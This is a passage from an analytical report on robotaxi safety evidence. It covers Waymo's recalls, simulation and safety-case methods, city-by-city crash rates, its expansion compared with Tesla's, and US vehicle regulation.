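The other defence is that one lesson can improve every car in a fleet, whereas a person's lesson usually improves only that person's driving. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo drove into floodwater on a 40 mile-per-hour road, and Waymo restricted its whole fleet the same day. NHTSA's recall file lists 3,791 cars. In another case, a car followed the directions of a police officer at a junction, lost sight of the officer for a moment and then had a collision. Waymo finished the repair for junctions where police direct traffic by hand two weeks before it filed the recall. Hogan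 expects engineers to work through such situations one recall at a time.

Software updates can fix faults quickly, but they can also spread them, as happened with the release that made Waymos drive past school buses. The quickest fixes restricted where or when the cars could drive. Keeping cars off freeways, for example, immediately prevents them from entering freeway closures, but it also shrinks their operating domain. The software repairs were meant to let the cars keep driving without such restrictions, but two of them, for freeway closures and for school buses, did not prevent further incidents.

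Companies could make their repairs much easier to judge by reporting how often their cars encountered a situation, as well as how often they failed in it, before and after each update. If Waymo's fleet had encountered 20,000 stopped school buses since the repair and passed ten of them, the remaining problem would be small, though it would still need work. If the fleet had encountered only 200, ten failures would justify the school district's request to keep the cars away.

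## Simulation, track tests and the safety case

The crash records in the earlier sections come from cars that companies had already decided to run without a driver. At the time of that decision, a company has few or no driverless miles to judge by. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in October 2020 but passed one million driverless miles only in January 2023, according to Waymo's *First Million Rider-Only Miles*. At the human crash rates on Waymo's Hub, human drivers would have had about four injury crashes over that distance and probably no serious ones. Waymo therefore had to rely mainly on simulation, closed tracks and test drives with an employee at the wheel. The same problem arises with every major software release, because the miles already recorded were driven with earlier software.

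### Replaying fatal crashes

One way to study rare crashes is to replay old ones. *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) covers 72 fatal crashes from 2008 to 2017 in Chandler, Arizona, where Waymo ran its first taxis. These were the crashes in which Waymo's software could have replaced a driver on a road it was allowed to use. According to a follow-up study, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022), an outside engineering firm reconstructed the crashes without knowing who would use the results.

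The simulator replaced one human driver at a time with the self-driving software. The software drove to the scene in its own way, timed so that it met the other vehicle much as the original driver had. It replaced 52 drivers who had caused the conflict, for example by running a red light, and 39 who had to respond to someone else's mistake.

| Driver replaced | Simulations | Collision avoided | Milder collision | No change |
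|---|---|---|---|---|
| Started the conflict | 52 | 52 | 0 | 0 |
| Had to respond | 39 | 32 | 4 | 3 |

In the three unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the back of the car.

The perfect score in the top row is less impressive than it looks, because software that obeys red lights and speed limits will not cause the crashes that people cause by breaking them. The sample also contains only crashes that people had, so replaying them would not reveal any kind of crash that driverless cars tend to cause but people rarely do. The researchers simulated each case only once, so the results don't show whether a slightly different speed or a late detection would have changed the outcome.

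### A driver who never looks away

The drivers in fatal crashes are also a weak benchmark, because many were drunk and some were probably distracted. Waymo's researchers therefore built a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger, and called it NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". No real driver matches it, since everyone looks away sometimes.

The hard part is deciding when the model should react. A laboratory test can time a driver's reaction from the moment a light comes on, but danger on the road can become clear gradually, as when a car waiting at a side street creeps forward and keeps going. *Measuring Surprise in the Wild* (2023) describes the idea behind Waymo's approach, which is to start timing when events begin to contradict what the driver expected.

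1. An analyst writes down what the driver expects at first (the car will wait) and the surprising alternative (it is pulling out).
2. The analyst marks the time *T₁* when evidence for the alternative begins and the time *T₂* when it ends.
3. The response time is *a* + *b*(*T₂* − *T₁*). Waymo fits *a* and *b* to real crashes and near-crashes in which the driver was watching the road.
4. The model then brakes, reaching its full deceleration of 8.3 metres per second squared in a little over a quarter of a second. The simulator also tries braking with a swerve to either side, and counts the best result.

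Suppose *a* is 0.6 seconds and *b* is 0.7, both invented values. The model responds after 0.95 seconds if the surprise builds over half a second, and after 2 seconds if it builds over two seconds. Lowering *a* makes the model faster in every situation. The marks in step 2 are partly a matter of judgement, and small differences matter because a car at 40 miles per hour travels 1.8 metres in a tenth of a second.

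Of the 36 crashes in which the responding driver could have done something, Waymo's ordinary driving prevented 20 before any emergency arose. The comparison between the software and NIEON covered the other 16.

| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo | NIEON |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided | 12 (75%) | 10 (62.5%) |
| Serious-injury risk removed | 93% | 84% |

A difference of two collisions is weak evidence that Waymo reacts better than an attentive person. The injury estimates are somewhat stronger evidence. At least one of the two drivers crashed in six of the conflicts, and Waymo had the lower injury risk in all six, mainly because it reacted sooner. But all six involved a vehicle turning left across the car's path, so they test only one situation.

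NIEON's own score also shows how much of the benefit comes from sobriety and attention alone. But as with the Santa Monica collision, the comparison tests only reactions, because NIEON takes over at the speed Waymo's software chose.

### Thirteen thousand scenarios and a test track

Waymo uses a much larger set of tests for a decision about a whole city. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes the set Waymo ran before starting driverless taxi rides in San Francisco and central Phoenix. It had more than 13,000 scenarios, nearly half of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. In one, a person jumps from the back of a double-parked lorry into the car's path.

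Staff act out many of the scenarios on a closed track, using mannequins where a person would be at risk, while a car's sensors record the scene. Engineers can then shift the other road users to leave less margin and test each new software release on the recording. Scenarios too dangerous to stage are fully synthetic.

Waymo sorts the scenarios into 35 groups and aims to at least match NIEON in each on both collisions and serious injuries, so a good score with turning cars can't make up for a bad one with pedestrians. Waymo also gives NIEON a faster response time for pedestrians and cyclists, which makes those tests harder to pass. Waymo's software met the standard, but these tests assume that all the sensors and computers are working. Waymo tests for failures separately.

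Waymo also uses the track to check its simulator. Before each launch, it repeats about 70 scenarios on the track with the same software and lets the car hit the mannequin if it fails to stop. The simulator passes if it produces at least as many collisions as the track. The check is sensible but leaves a large gap, because it works only with soft targets. The four collisions that Waymo's software could not avoid in the Chandler study were with turning vehicles, and nobody can safely stage such collisions this way at full speed.

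### Why disengagement counts mislead

A disengagement occurs when the test driver takes over or the system gives up control during a test drive. California long required companies to report disengagements every year, and journalists ranked companies by the miles between them. A company could climb the ranking by testing on empty suburban roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which makes testing more dangerous. The count also treats a takeover prompted by mild unease the same as one that prevented a crash with a cyclist.

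It is more useful to ask what would have happened if the employee had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes how Waymo estimates this with a simulator, which starts with the car's position, speed and sensor recordings just before the takeover and lets the software drive on. If the simulated car overlaps with another road user, engineers may also have to simulate how that person would have reacted. Over 6.1 million miles in 2019, Waymo counted 47 contacts, of which 18 were real and 29 simulated. Most of that year's collision record therefore depended on the simulator, including its assumptions about other people.

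### Simulated people and unlisted hazards

Simulation results depend heavily on those assumptions. If simulated drivers brake more readily than real ones, the simulation will miss collisions that would happen on the road. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) called the modelling of human behaviour an active area of research and said that neither simulation nor real driving was enough on its own.

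Researchers have since made simulated people more realistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) presents CrashSim, a program that generates crashes in four stages: someone forms an intention, notices the risk, reacts and collides. The timing and braking in its crashes matched real crashes more closely than those produced by competing programs. That makes it a better source of test cases, but matching past crashes does not establish how people behave around a driverless taxi. Some may cut in front of one because they expect it to give way.

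*ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests whether recent AI driving models react when an object appears in their path. Such a test is fair only if a good driver could pass it, but when the object appeared half a second ahead, 22% to 28% of the collisions were unavoidable even with hard braking. A car at 30 miles per hour covers 6.7 metres in half a second and needs about 11 metres to stop. Excluding the unavoidable cases changed the results by at most 0.2 percentage points, so they did not distort the benchmark.

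Better simulation does little about hazards that nobody has thought of. Kusano and colleagues checked their scenario library against 419 simulated collisions that followed takeovers in test drives. The library lacked 106 (25%) of them, even though Waymo had been developing the method for about six years. Nearly half of the missing cases involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unexpected ways. Waymo added scenarios to cover the gaps, but checking the expanded library against a new set of collisions would better measure how complete it had become.

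The crash record now allows a partial check on the early simulations, and it is consistent with them. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* found the largest reduction at intersections, while the Hub shows the smallest in rear-end collisions, which the simulated car could not prevent. But replaying Chandler's fatal crashes was unlikely to expose the kinds of faults that led to Waymo's recalls, such as those involving school buses and floodwater. Waymo predicts a collision rate before each major release. If it published each prediction in advance, outsiders could compare it with the actual rate and judge how far to trust the next one.

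### How a safety case works

A company needs a way to combine this evidence into a decision. UL 4600, which Koopman helped write, is a safety standard for autonomous products. It calls for a safety case, which it defines as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The company has to state and defend its own claims, and the standard does not prescribe a technology or a maximum crash rate.

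*Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo makes its safety case. For each test method, Waymo argues that the pass mark is reasonable and that credible evidence shows the system meets it. Critics of safety cases warn that the people who write them tend to collect only favourable evidence, so Waymo's template has separate columns for limitations and counter-arguments. The paper describes the method but does not include the completed case.

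The part of a hypothetical safety case that covers construction zones might claim that the car enters a closed lane no more than once in every 10,000 closures it meets.

| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The test library covers the closures that cars will meet | Road agencies' permits; recordings from test drives | New drives keep finding layouts that the library lacks |
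| The simulator reproduces what the sensors detect | The same layouts on a track, with the same software | The car misses a cone on the track that it detects in simulation |
| The car stays out of closed lanes | 30,000 varied simulations without an entry | The car enters when avoiding another hazard |
| One entry in 10,000 is acceptable | The rate for attentive drivers; the likely harm to workers | Attentive drivers enter far less often |
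| The claim holds in service | A log of every closure met and every entry | Three entries in the first 5,000 closures |

The figure of 30,000 simulations comes from the zero-event rule, but the simulations count in full only if independent. A hundred small variations on each of 300 layouts would be much weaker evidence. In the last row, a car that met the limit would have only about a 1.4% chance of three or more entries in 5,000 closures. Waymo's cars had eleven incursions into closed freeway lanes in the autumn, so they would have had to encounter at least 110,000 closures to stay within the limit.

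When a claim in a safety case fails, the company should stop relying on it. It might keep its cars away from closures, find out which step of the argument was wrong and rebuild from there. If no incident ever changes a safety case, it is probably too vague to be useful.

### Waymo's criteria and its auditor

Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, list twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before a major release.

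| Subject | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Design and security | System safety; cybersecurity; verification of requirements |
| Collisions | Collision avoidance tests; predicted collision rate; situations with high injury potential |
| Conduct on the road | Traffic rules; pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; improper stops and stranded cars |
| Handling of problems | Severity of software bugs; management of known risks; monitoring in service |

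The criterion on stops and stranded cars is welcome, because crash statistics miss most of the harm these cause. The specialists who run each method report to a committee of senior staff, and a Safety Board makes the final decision. The board can limit a release to certain conditions, cap its mileage or introduce it gradually. Waymo fixes the targets before each review, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing result.

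Waymo has not published the targets in this list, so outsiders can't tell how hard they are to meet. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators must first agree on what to measure. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) acknowledges that companies have no consensus on how to show that a car is ready. The lack of consensus is a reason not to impose Waymo's targets on other companies, but it hardly justifies keeping them secret.

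Outside audits have examined how companies manage their safety cases more than whether the conclusions are correct. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD had reviewed its policies for managing the safety case, interviewed staff and found that the programme followed an industry consortium's guidance and an international standard. An auditor can confirm that a company has evidence for every claim and reviews that evidence properly, without judging whether the predicted collision rate is right.

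For an earlier review of Waymo's work with emergency services, TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course driving tests in which the car had to recognise officers' instructions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). Two years later, Waymo recalled its cars over their handling of junctions where police direct traffic by hand. The track tests showed that the car could follow an officer's instructions, but not how often it would fail to.

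Aurora has published the structure of its safety case, and the delivery company Gatik has published a framework for assessing its own. These documents list the questions a company asks itself, and they are only as useful as the answers. Tesla does not appear to have published a comparable framework or readiness criteria, so the public has little besides the subsequent crash reports to judge its decision to remove the monitors in Austin.

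### When a good average is not enough

Waymo and the standards it follows define safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Koopman (2025), in *Quick Look At Redefining Safety*, compared this to calling food non-toxic, which does not mean the food is edible. In his view, the definition means only that a car is not dangerous enough to recall.

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, agree that a driverless fleet should be at least as safe overall as human drivers. They add that it must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or drive in ways that would be negligent for a human driver. They also want companies to follow the industry's safety standards, satisfy regulators on specific dangers, and address ethics and fairness.

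Koopman and Widen's examples show why an average can mislead. In one, road deaths fall by half, but everyone the cars kill is a child getting on or off a school bus. In another, pedestrian deaths fall by 90%, but all those that remain happen because the cars roll through stop signs. Few people would accept either result. Koopman and Widen see no reason to treat a company differently from a person, who would still be liable for killing someone by running a red light even after saving a thousand lives.

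A low average crash rate can also result from equipment other than the driving software. If driverless cars have automatic emergency braking and most other cars don't, the driverless fleet may have fewer crashes even if the software drives worse than a person would in the same car.

Some supporters of early deployment argue that delay leads to deaths. Koopman and Widen cite a 2017 RAND study by Kalra and Groves, which popularised the idea that self-driving cars should be allowed on the road even if they are only 10% safer than human drivers. This argument would be powerful if the improvement were certain, but by RAND's own arithmetic, showing a 10% reduction in deaths would take well over 11 billion miles of driving, so nobody could know in time that the cars were that much safer.

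Waymo's 93% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians shows that risk has not shifted onto pedestrians as a whole. It is much weaker evidence about road workers or children near school buses, because they are involved in too small a share of crashes to affect the total.

Favarò and colleagues also call the choice between averages and single events a false one, since Waymo's criteria cover both. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) likewise proposes separate limits for a fleet's overall risk and for its risk in particular scenarios. Waymo's published position therefore agrees with much of Koopman's. The two differ over what should happen when the average is good but one result is bad. Koopman and Widen want a fleet to meet all their conditions at once. Waymo's board weighs its criteria together, and none automatically outranks the others, although single events have blocked releases in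 the past. A fleet that repeatedly passed stopped school buses would fail Koopman's negligence test, however few people it injured. Under Waymo's approach, the board could let the fleet keep driving while engineers worked on a repair.

Koopman's approach is better for dangers that a company already knows about and could easily avoid, such as driving near schools at drop-off time. It is harder to apply to crash statistics for small groups. If regulators compared 20 groups of road users, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would on average fail for one group by chance. Regulators would therefore have to choose a few groups in advance and, if the results were bad for any other group, investigate before restricting the fleet.

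## How far driverless service reaches

Waymo's crash record comes from parts of five cities, and a safety case covers only the environment it was written for. To drive everywhere, a company has to extend its service to new streets, weather and traffic rules, and show each time that its cars can handle them. Waymo now carries the public in fifteen cities, but its service areas cover about 0.05% of the land in the United States.

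### Fifteen cities

Waymo opened service in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September 2026, bringing its total to 14 cities. Las Vegas became the fifteenth on 14 September, according to the Taiwanese news report *Waymo自駕計程車駛入拉斯維加斯 成美國第15座營運城市* (商傳媒, 2026). Critics point out that Waymo serves only part of each city, but CleanTechnica's *Waymo Invites Riders in 3 New Cities! Now In 14* (2026) argues that all robotaxi services start this way.

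The areas vary widely in size. The April figures below are estimates by Electrek (2026), and the later ones come from Waymo.

| Area | Square miles | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 315 | April 2026 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 260 | April 2026 |
| Los Angeles | 120 | April 2026 |
| Austin | 90 to 130 | April 2026 |
| Atlanta | 65 | April 2026 |
| Miami | 60 | April 2026 |
| Orlando | 60 | April 2026 |
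| Nashville | 50 | September 2026 |
| Las Vegas | 24 | October 2026 |

In May, Waymo said it would soon cover more than 1,400 square miles in 11 cities. Las Vegas added 24 square miles, and an expansion in late October added nearly 250 across five cities. If Denver, San Diego and Tampa each opened with about 50 square miles, as Nashville did, the total is roughly 1,800 square miles.

| | United States | Waymo's service area | Share |
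|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 3.5 million square miles | 1,800 | 0.05% |
| Urban land | About 106,000 square miles | 1,800 | 1.7% |
| Public roads | About 4.2 million miles | 27,000, at 15 miles of road per square mile | 0.6% |
| Population | About 340 million | 9 million, at 5,000 people per square mile | 2.6% |

The last two rows are rough because they assume typical densities for a large American city. At 3,000 to 7,000 people per square mile, the population share would be 1.6% to 3.7%.

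Partial coverage rules out more trips than the area suggests, because a taxi has to reach both ends of the trip. If a service area contained half the places that people in a region travel to, and the two ends of each trip were unrelated, only a quarter of trips would fit inside it. The real share is higher because most trips are short, but the need to cover both ends still makes it worthwhile to extend service areas in existing cities. The October expansion took Waymo's cars south to Torrance in Los Angeles and north to La Jolla in San Diego.

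Lambert (2026) noted in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* that the added territory was about as big as Tesla's entire Houston service area. Tesla's Houston area is therefore larger than Waymo's service area in most of its cities. But a company can serve a large area with very few cars, so area is a poor guide to how much a fleet drives or how long people wait for a ride.

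### Snow, freeways and driving on the left

The cars' stated operating domain is much wider than the actual service. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with California's Public Utilities Commission, lists every type of road a taxi might use, including rural roads, at every speed limit and at any hour. It also includes all rain and fog, which goes beyond Waymo's 2024 weather limits. The main exclusion is driverless operation on roads with widespread accumulated snow or ice. Waymo can restrict its cars further at any time, as it did after one drove into floodwater.

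| Condition | Waymo's position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Night, rain and fog | In service, with restrictions when Waymo judges them necessary |
| Widespread snow or ice | Excluded from driverless operation in California |
| Rural roads | Allowed in California, but its service areas are mostly urban |
| Freeways | Open to riders from November 2025; withdrawn a year later |
| Airports | In service at several, including San Antonio and Las Vegas |
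| Countries that drive on the left | Plans for London, Tokyo and Singapore |
| Other countries that drive on the right | Plans for Munich, Madrid and Toronto |

Rural roads are a serious gap in the safety evidence. About 40% of American road deaths happen on them, often at high speed and far from a hospital. Even where driverless cars are allowed on these roads, they will need to drive many miles there before there is evidence of how safe they are.

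Losing freeways also limits the service more than the coverage map shows. *Waymo Is Officially Hitting the Highway* described a 45-mile trip down US 101 from near San Francisco City Hall to San Jose's airport, which became possible in November 2025. Without the freeway, the car has to take city streets, and few people with a flight to catch would choose that route.

Winter in Denver will test Waymo's driverless service. Prentzel (2026) reported in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday* that the service there began with selected riders. Six weeks later, Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Diego and Tampa but not in Denver, although all three cities had started on the same day (Waymo, 2026). Snow is an obvious possible reason, but Waymo may instead have had fewer cars ready in Denver.

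If Waymo had to stop for 30 snowy days a year, people in Denver could still use it on 92% of days. That may be good enough for a taxi company, but not for someone who has sold their car and needs to get to work, and it would not meet the "everywhere" definition of solved.

Abroad, Waymo is mostly at an early stage. It had begun testing in Tokyo by July 2025, and it does not expect its first riders in Toronto until 2028. AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reported in August that Waymo would start in Germany by mapping streets and testing with specialist drivers. In places that drive on the left, such as Tokyo, right turns cross oncoming traffic and pedestrians look the other way first. Local signs and priority rules also differ, so mirroring the software is not enough.

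### What it takes to enter a city

Waymo follows roughly the same steps in each new city.

1. **Mapping.** Staff drive the cars by hand and record the streets. Wessling (2025), in *Waymo is bringing its robotaxis to Las Vegas, San Diego, and Detroit*, explained that the cars use the map to keep track of their location. In Sacramento, Waymo (2026) began this step in February.
2. **Driving with specialists.** The system drives while an employee at the wheel watches and can take over.
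3. **Validation.** Waymo checks the system against local roads and traffic laws, and changes the software where necessary. Its California filing calls the technology "highly transferable" but commits the company to this step in every new area.
4. **Employee rides.** The cars drive with nobody at the wheel and carry only Waymo's staff. Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa reached this stage in the summer of 2026, according to Quartz (2026).
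5. **Invited riders.** Waymo admits people gradually from a list.
6. **Open service.** Anyone with the app can request a ride.

Airports and freeways need further tests. In August, Waymo was testing driverless cars at the terminals of Dallas Love Field. It also planned to start tests on the city's freeways, tests it called "the final step" before offering freeway routes to riders.

### Is each new city quicker?

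Waymo (2025) claimed that its system could handle new cities faster than before, and the dates support this. The table shows the time from the first driverless cars to a service open to everyone.

| City | Driverless cars begin | Open to everyone | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2017 | October 2020 | 3 years |
| San Francisco | 2022 | June 2024 | About 2 years |
| Dallas | Late 2025 | August 2026 | About 8 months |
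| San Antonio | Late 2025 | October 2026 | About 11 months |
| San Diego | July 2026 | October 2026 | About 3 months |

The start dates for the Texas cities come from an industry newsletter, Road to Autonomy (*Waymo's Expansive Week*). San Antonio took longer partly because Waymo paused the service there after launching it.

Part of the improvement has little to do with Waymo getting better at entering cities. Waymo was still building the product in Phoenix, and it needed several state approvals in San Francisco. It also chose the recent cities, presumably because it expected launches there to go well.

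San Diego, Las Vegas and Detroit allow a better comparison, because Waymo began driving in all three on 3 November 2025. San Diego had its first public riders ten months later, and Las Vegas two weeks after that. Detroit, the only one with long, snowy winters, still had no public service in late October 2026. Waymo had never given a date for Detroit, so it probably expected the city to take longer. Waymo's launches are getting quicker in cities that resemble those it already serves, but there is little evidence yet about other cities.

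Waymo's Las Vegas launch adds evidence on whether its software can adapt to a new vehicle as well as new streets, because the company launched there mainly with the Ojai, a new van with its sixth-generation sensors.

A shorter wait also does not prove a lower cost, because Waymo could enter a city in half the time by sending twice as many specialists. Better evidence would be the hours staff drove in each city before the first driverless trip, and the number of faults they found that Waymo had not encountered elsewhere. If both fell with each city, the cost of adding a city would be falling too.

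### Do low crash rates carry over?

Through March 2026, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes ranged from 62% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco. The results were similar three months later.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles, to June | Human drivers | Reduction to March | Reduction to June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 62% | 65% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 72% | 71% |
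| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 79% | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 86% | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 90% |

Waymo's crash rate is slightly higher in San Francisco than in Phoenix, although the percentages make its driving look much better in San Francisco. Most of the variation in the percentages comes from the human drivers, whose crash rate in San Francisco is more than three times their rate in Phoenix. Waymo's own rates differ far less. If its true rate were the same in all five cities, differences at least this large would still appear by chance about 18% of the time. Waymo's rate is highest in Los Angeles, about 40% above its rate in the other four cities combined, but some city would rank highest even if the differences were due to chance.

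Atlanta, which Waymo added to the data in the March update, is a fair test of whether the company's safety record carries over to a new city. Waymo had about five injury crashes in its first 5.4 million miles there. At its rate in the other four cities, it would have had about four, and human drivers would have had about 36 over the same distance.

Austin shows that a city's early crash figures can mislead. Benzinga told investors in *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) that one city, Austin, had "bucked the trend", because the IIHS study found a slightly higher crash rate for Waymo than for human drivers there. That rate was based on two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, with about 11 injury crashes compared with 68 expected from human drivers.

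Good results in five cities do not show that Waymo would do well in a sixth. Suppose Waymo would do worse than human drivers in 45% of American cities. Five cities picked at random would still all produce good results slightly more than 5% of the time, so we can't rule this out at the usual 5% threshold. The calculation is too pessimistic because it ignores how large Waymo's advantage was in each city. But it is also too generous, because Waymo did not pick its cities at random and all five have warm or mild climates.

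The benefit in a sixth city would also depend on how safely people drive there. If Waymo kept its average rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles in a city where human drivers have only one, the reduction would be 33%, not 82%. Waymo's rate would probably fall too, though nobody knows by how much, because many of its crashes happen when someone else hits its car, and careful drivers do that less often.

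Publishing a prediction for each new city would test this. In a city where human drivers have three injury crashes per million miles, five million miles would be enough for a first answer, because human drivers would have 15 crashes over that distance and Waymo should have about three.

### Detailed maps or a driver for every road

Waymo and Tesla have chosen different ways to reach more roads. Waymo starts with a small area and tries to make driverless operation safe there before adding another. Its cars use a detailed map and three main kinds of sensor. Cameras capture colour and the text on signs, but software has to estimate distance from their images. Lidar measures distance directly by timing laser pulses. Radar measures speed well and works in fog, but its picture is coarse.

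BriefTea's *Waymo expands robotaxi service before Tesla's Cybercab launch* summarised Waymo's argument that fully autonomous cars need several kinds of sensor to be safe at scale. The argument depends on the sensors making independent errors. If cameras and lidar each miss one hazard in 1,000, and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only one in a million. But some conditions, such as heavy spray, affect both. If even 1% of the camera's misses had a cause that also defeated lidar, the two together would miss about one hazard in 90,000. That is still far fewer than either sensor would miss alone, but many more than if their misses were unrelated.

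Tesla relies mainly on cameras and on software that learns to drive from examples. It aims for a system that works on any road without a detailed map, and it releases the software to customers who supervise it. The best argument for this approach is the amount of driving it covers. Tesla's customers probably drive over 600 million miles a month with driver assistance, compared with about 17 million for Waymo's taxis. A situation that arises once in 10 million miles would occur more than 60 times a month in Tesla's fleet and about twice in Waymo's. Tesla benefits only if it can find those situations in the data and work out what the car should have done. A customer who takes over at the right time helps with both.

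Tesla's strongest evidence is the range of places where its supervised system can drive. The system can handle long trips across the United States, including the coast-to-coast drive in 2025, and that year Tesla also released it in Australia and New Zealand, where people drive on the left. Waymo has nothing comparable. But a person was responsible for the car on all of those roads. Tesla's driverless taxis, like Waymo's, stay within set boundaries, and their roughly two million reported miles are under 1% of Waymo's driverless total.

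There is also some evidence against relying on cameras. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's driver assistance after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. Another kind of sensor should help most in these conditions, though four crashes cannot establish that lidar or radar would have prevented them.

The choice of sensors is separate from the choice of software. Wayve, a London company, also builds a learned driver that does not depend on detailed maps, and in 2025 it took supervised cars to scores of cities in Europe, North America and Japan. Yet the prototypes that Nissan built with Wayve's software have 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar. Waymo now uses large learned models and fewer sensors. According to *Waymo Production Autonomous Driving Deployment*, a set of unofficial notes by kvynlim, its new vehicles have 13 cameras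 instead of 29 and four lidars instead of five, and still have six radars. Waymo cut mostly cameras, so it evidently still thinks lidar is worth paying for.

Rare situations are hard for both strategies. In 2025 Waymo released 4,021 short recordings for researchers to test learned driving software on, chosen from situations that make up less than 0.03% of ordinary driving. The test compares the path the software proposes with paths that human raters have scored. This is a good way to find obvious mistakes, but the recording continues unchanged whatever the software proposes, so the test can't show whether a small error would have led to a worse one two seconds later.

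On present evidence, Waymo's approach is better for removing the driver, but Tesla's has a better chance of reaching many places quickly if it can work without supervision. Convincing results would be millions of driverless miles for Tesla in cities where it had done little local testing, and driverless service through a normal Detroit winter for Waymo.

### What limits growth now

Waymo does not publish what its vehicles cost. Outside estimates for the older Jaguars, including their equipment, are well above $100,000, while Musk has promised a Cybercab for less than $30,000. This difference matters less than it may seem because a taxi spreads its cost over many rides. A car that gives 24 rides a day completes about 43,800 in five years.

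| Cost of the vehicle | Cost per ride over five years | If it lasts half as long |
|---|---|---|
| $150,000 | $3.42 | $6.85 |
| $30,000 | $0.68 | $1.37 |

The cheaper car would save $2.74 a ride, or $5.48 if the cars wore out in half the time. That would be a significant advantage in competing on price, but Waymo could still compete, since its rides in San Francisco averaged about $20 in 2025. The saving would disappear if the cheaper car needed more remote staff or spent more of the day parked. The difference in car price matters far more for privately owned cars, which make only a few trips a day.

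Waymo also seems to have enough money to buy vehicles. It raised $16 billion in February 2026, according to 商傳媒. Growing from 4,000 cars to its target of 20,000 would cost $2.4 billion even at $150,000 each. Depots, chargers and staff cost extra, and outsiders can't tell whether an average ride makes a profit without seeing Waymo's accounts.

Demand looks strong for now. More than 100,000 people had expressed interest in riding with Waymo in Las Vegas by the time service opened there, and the company carried nearly 150,000 people in Dallas before opening to everyone. Joining a waiting list is free, so sign-ups are little guide to what people will pay once the novelty wears off. But Waymo would have no reason to keep people waiting if it had too few customers.

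The number of vehicles is a more immediate limit. Waymo has about 2.2 cars per square mile of service area. To cover all urban land in the United States at that density, it would need about 235,000 cars. Its target of 20,000 would cover only around 9%. Many urban areas are less densely populated than the ones Waymo serves now, so it could serve them with fewer cars per square mile, but each car would then spend more time driving empty between customers.

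Driving ability is the main limit on driverless service in snow and, since the failures at roadworks, on freeways. More cars would not help with either. Limited ability probably also explains much of the delay between the first test drives and the first riders in a new city, because Waymo spends that time checking what its system can do there.

The need for permission restricts driverless service in some places but hardly at all in others. Nevada's limits are unlikely to hold Waymo or Tesla back soon. The state will let Waymo run up to 1,000 cars in the Las Vegas area over the next year and Tesla up to 5,000, according to 商傳媒. Waymo's limit equals 42 cars per square mile of its service area there, nearly 20 times its national average, and Tesla's is about five times its estimated national fleet.

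California was slower to approve Waymo's expansion. The state's DMV approved the larger territory in November 2025, but the Public Utilities Commission did not approve it until 14 August 2026, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo announces big CA service expansion across Bay Area, Los Angeles* (2026) reported. San Diego's first public riders followed 18 days later, but the commission's approval may not have determined the timing, since Denver and Tampa, which needed no approval from California, opened the same day. Sacramento was in the same approved territory and still had no public service in late October.

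## What regulators require

The United States has no federal driving test for automated cars. Federal law regulates the vehicle, while each state decides who may drive on its roads and on what terms. Britain, the European Union and China require approval before a car carries the public without a driver, but they differ over how safe the car must be. Some regulators ask for very little evidence of safety before granting a permit, and a permit is evidence of safety only if the regulator required some.

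### Certifying the car

Federal safety standards cover equipment and crash protection, such as brakes, lights, mirrors and airbags. Manufacturers self-certify that their vehicles comply, and NHTSA checks afterwards. None of the standards covers how automated software drives. A car that ran red lights could comply with all of them, though NHTSA could still pursue a recall for a safety defect.

Waymo's taxis have steering wheels and pedals, so they can meet the standards with little trouble. Cars without manual controls are harder to certify because, as NHTSA's research found, some standards refer to a driver or describe tests in which a person operates the controls. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said that no federal standard requires a steering wheel, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). In *DOT ready to put the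 brakes on brake pedal requirement*, Cannon (2026) confirmed with the agency that none requires an accelerator pedal either. However, the brake standard does require a foot control.

### The Cybercab inquiry

Tesla began its commercial Cybercab service in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day. The opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), notes that the car has no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. Tesla had certified that the car met all "applicable" standards. The dispute is over which standards are applicable, since Tesla may have decided that some do not apply to a car with no driver.

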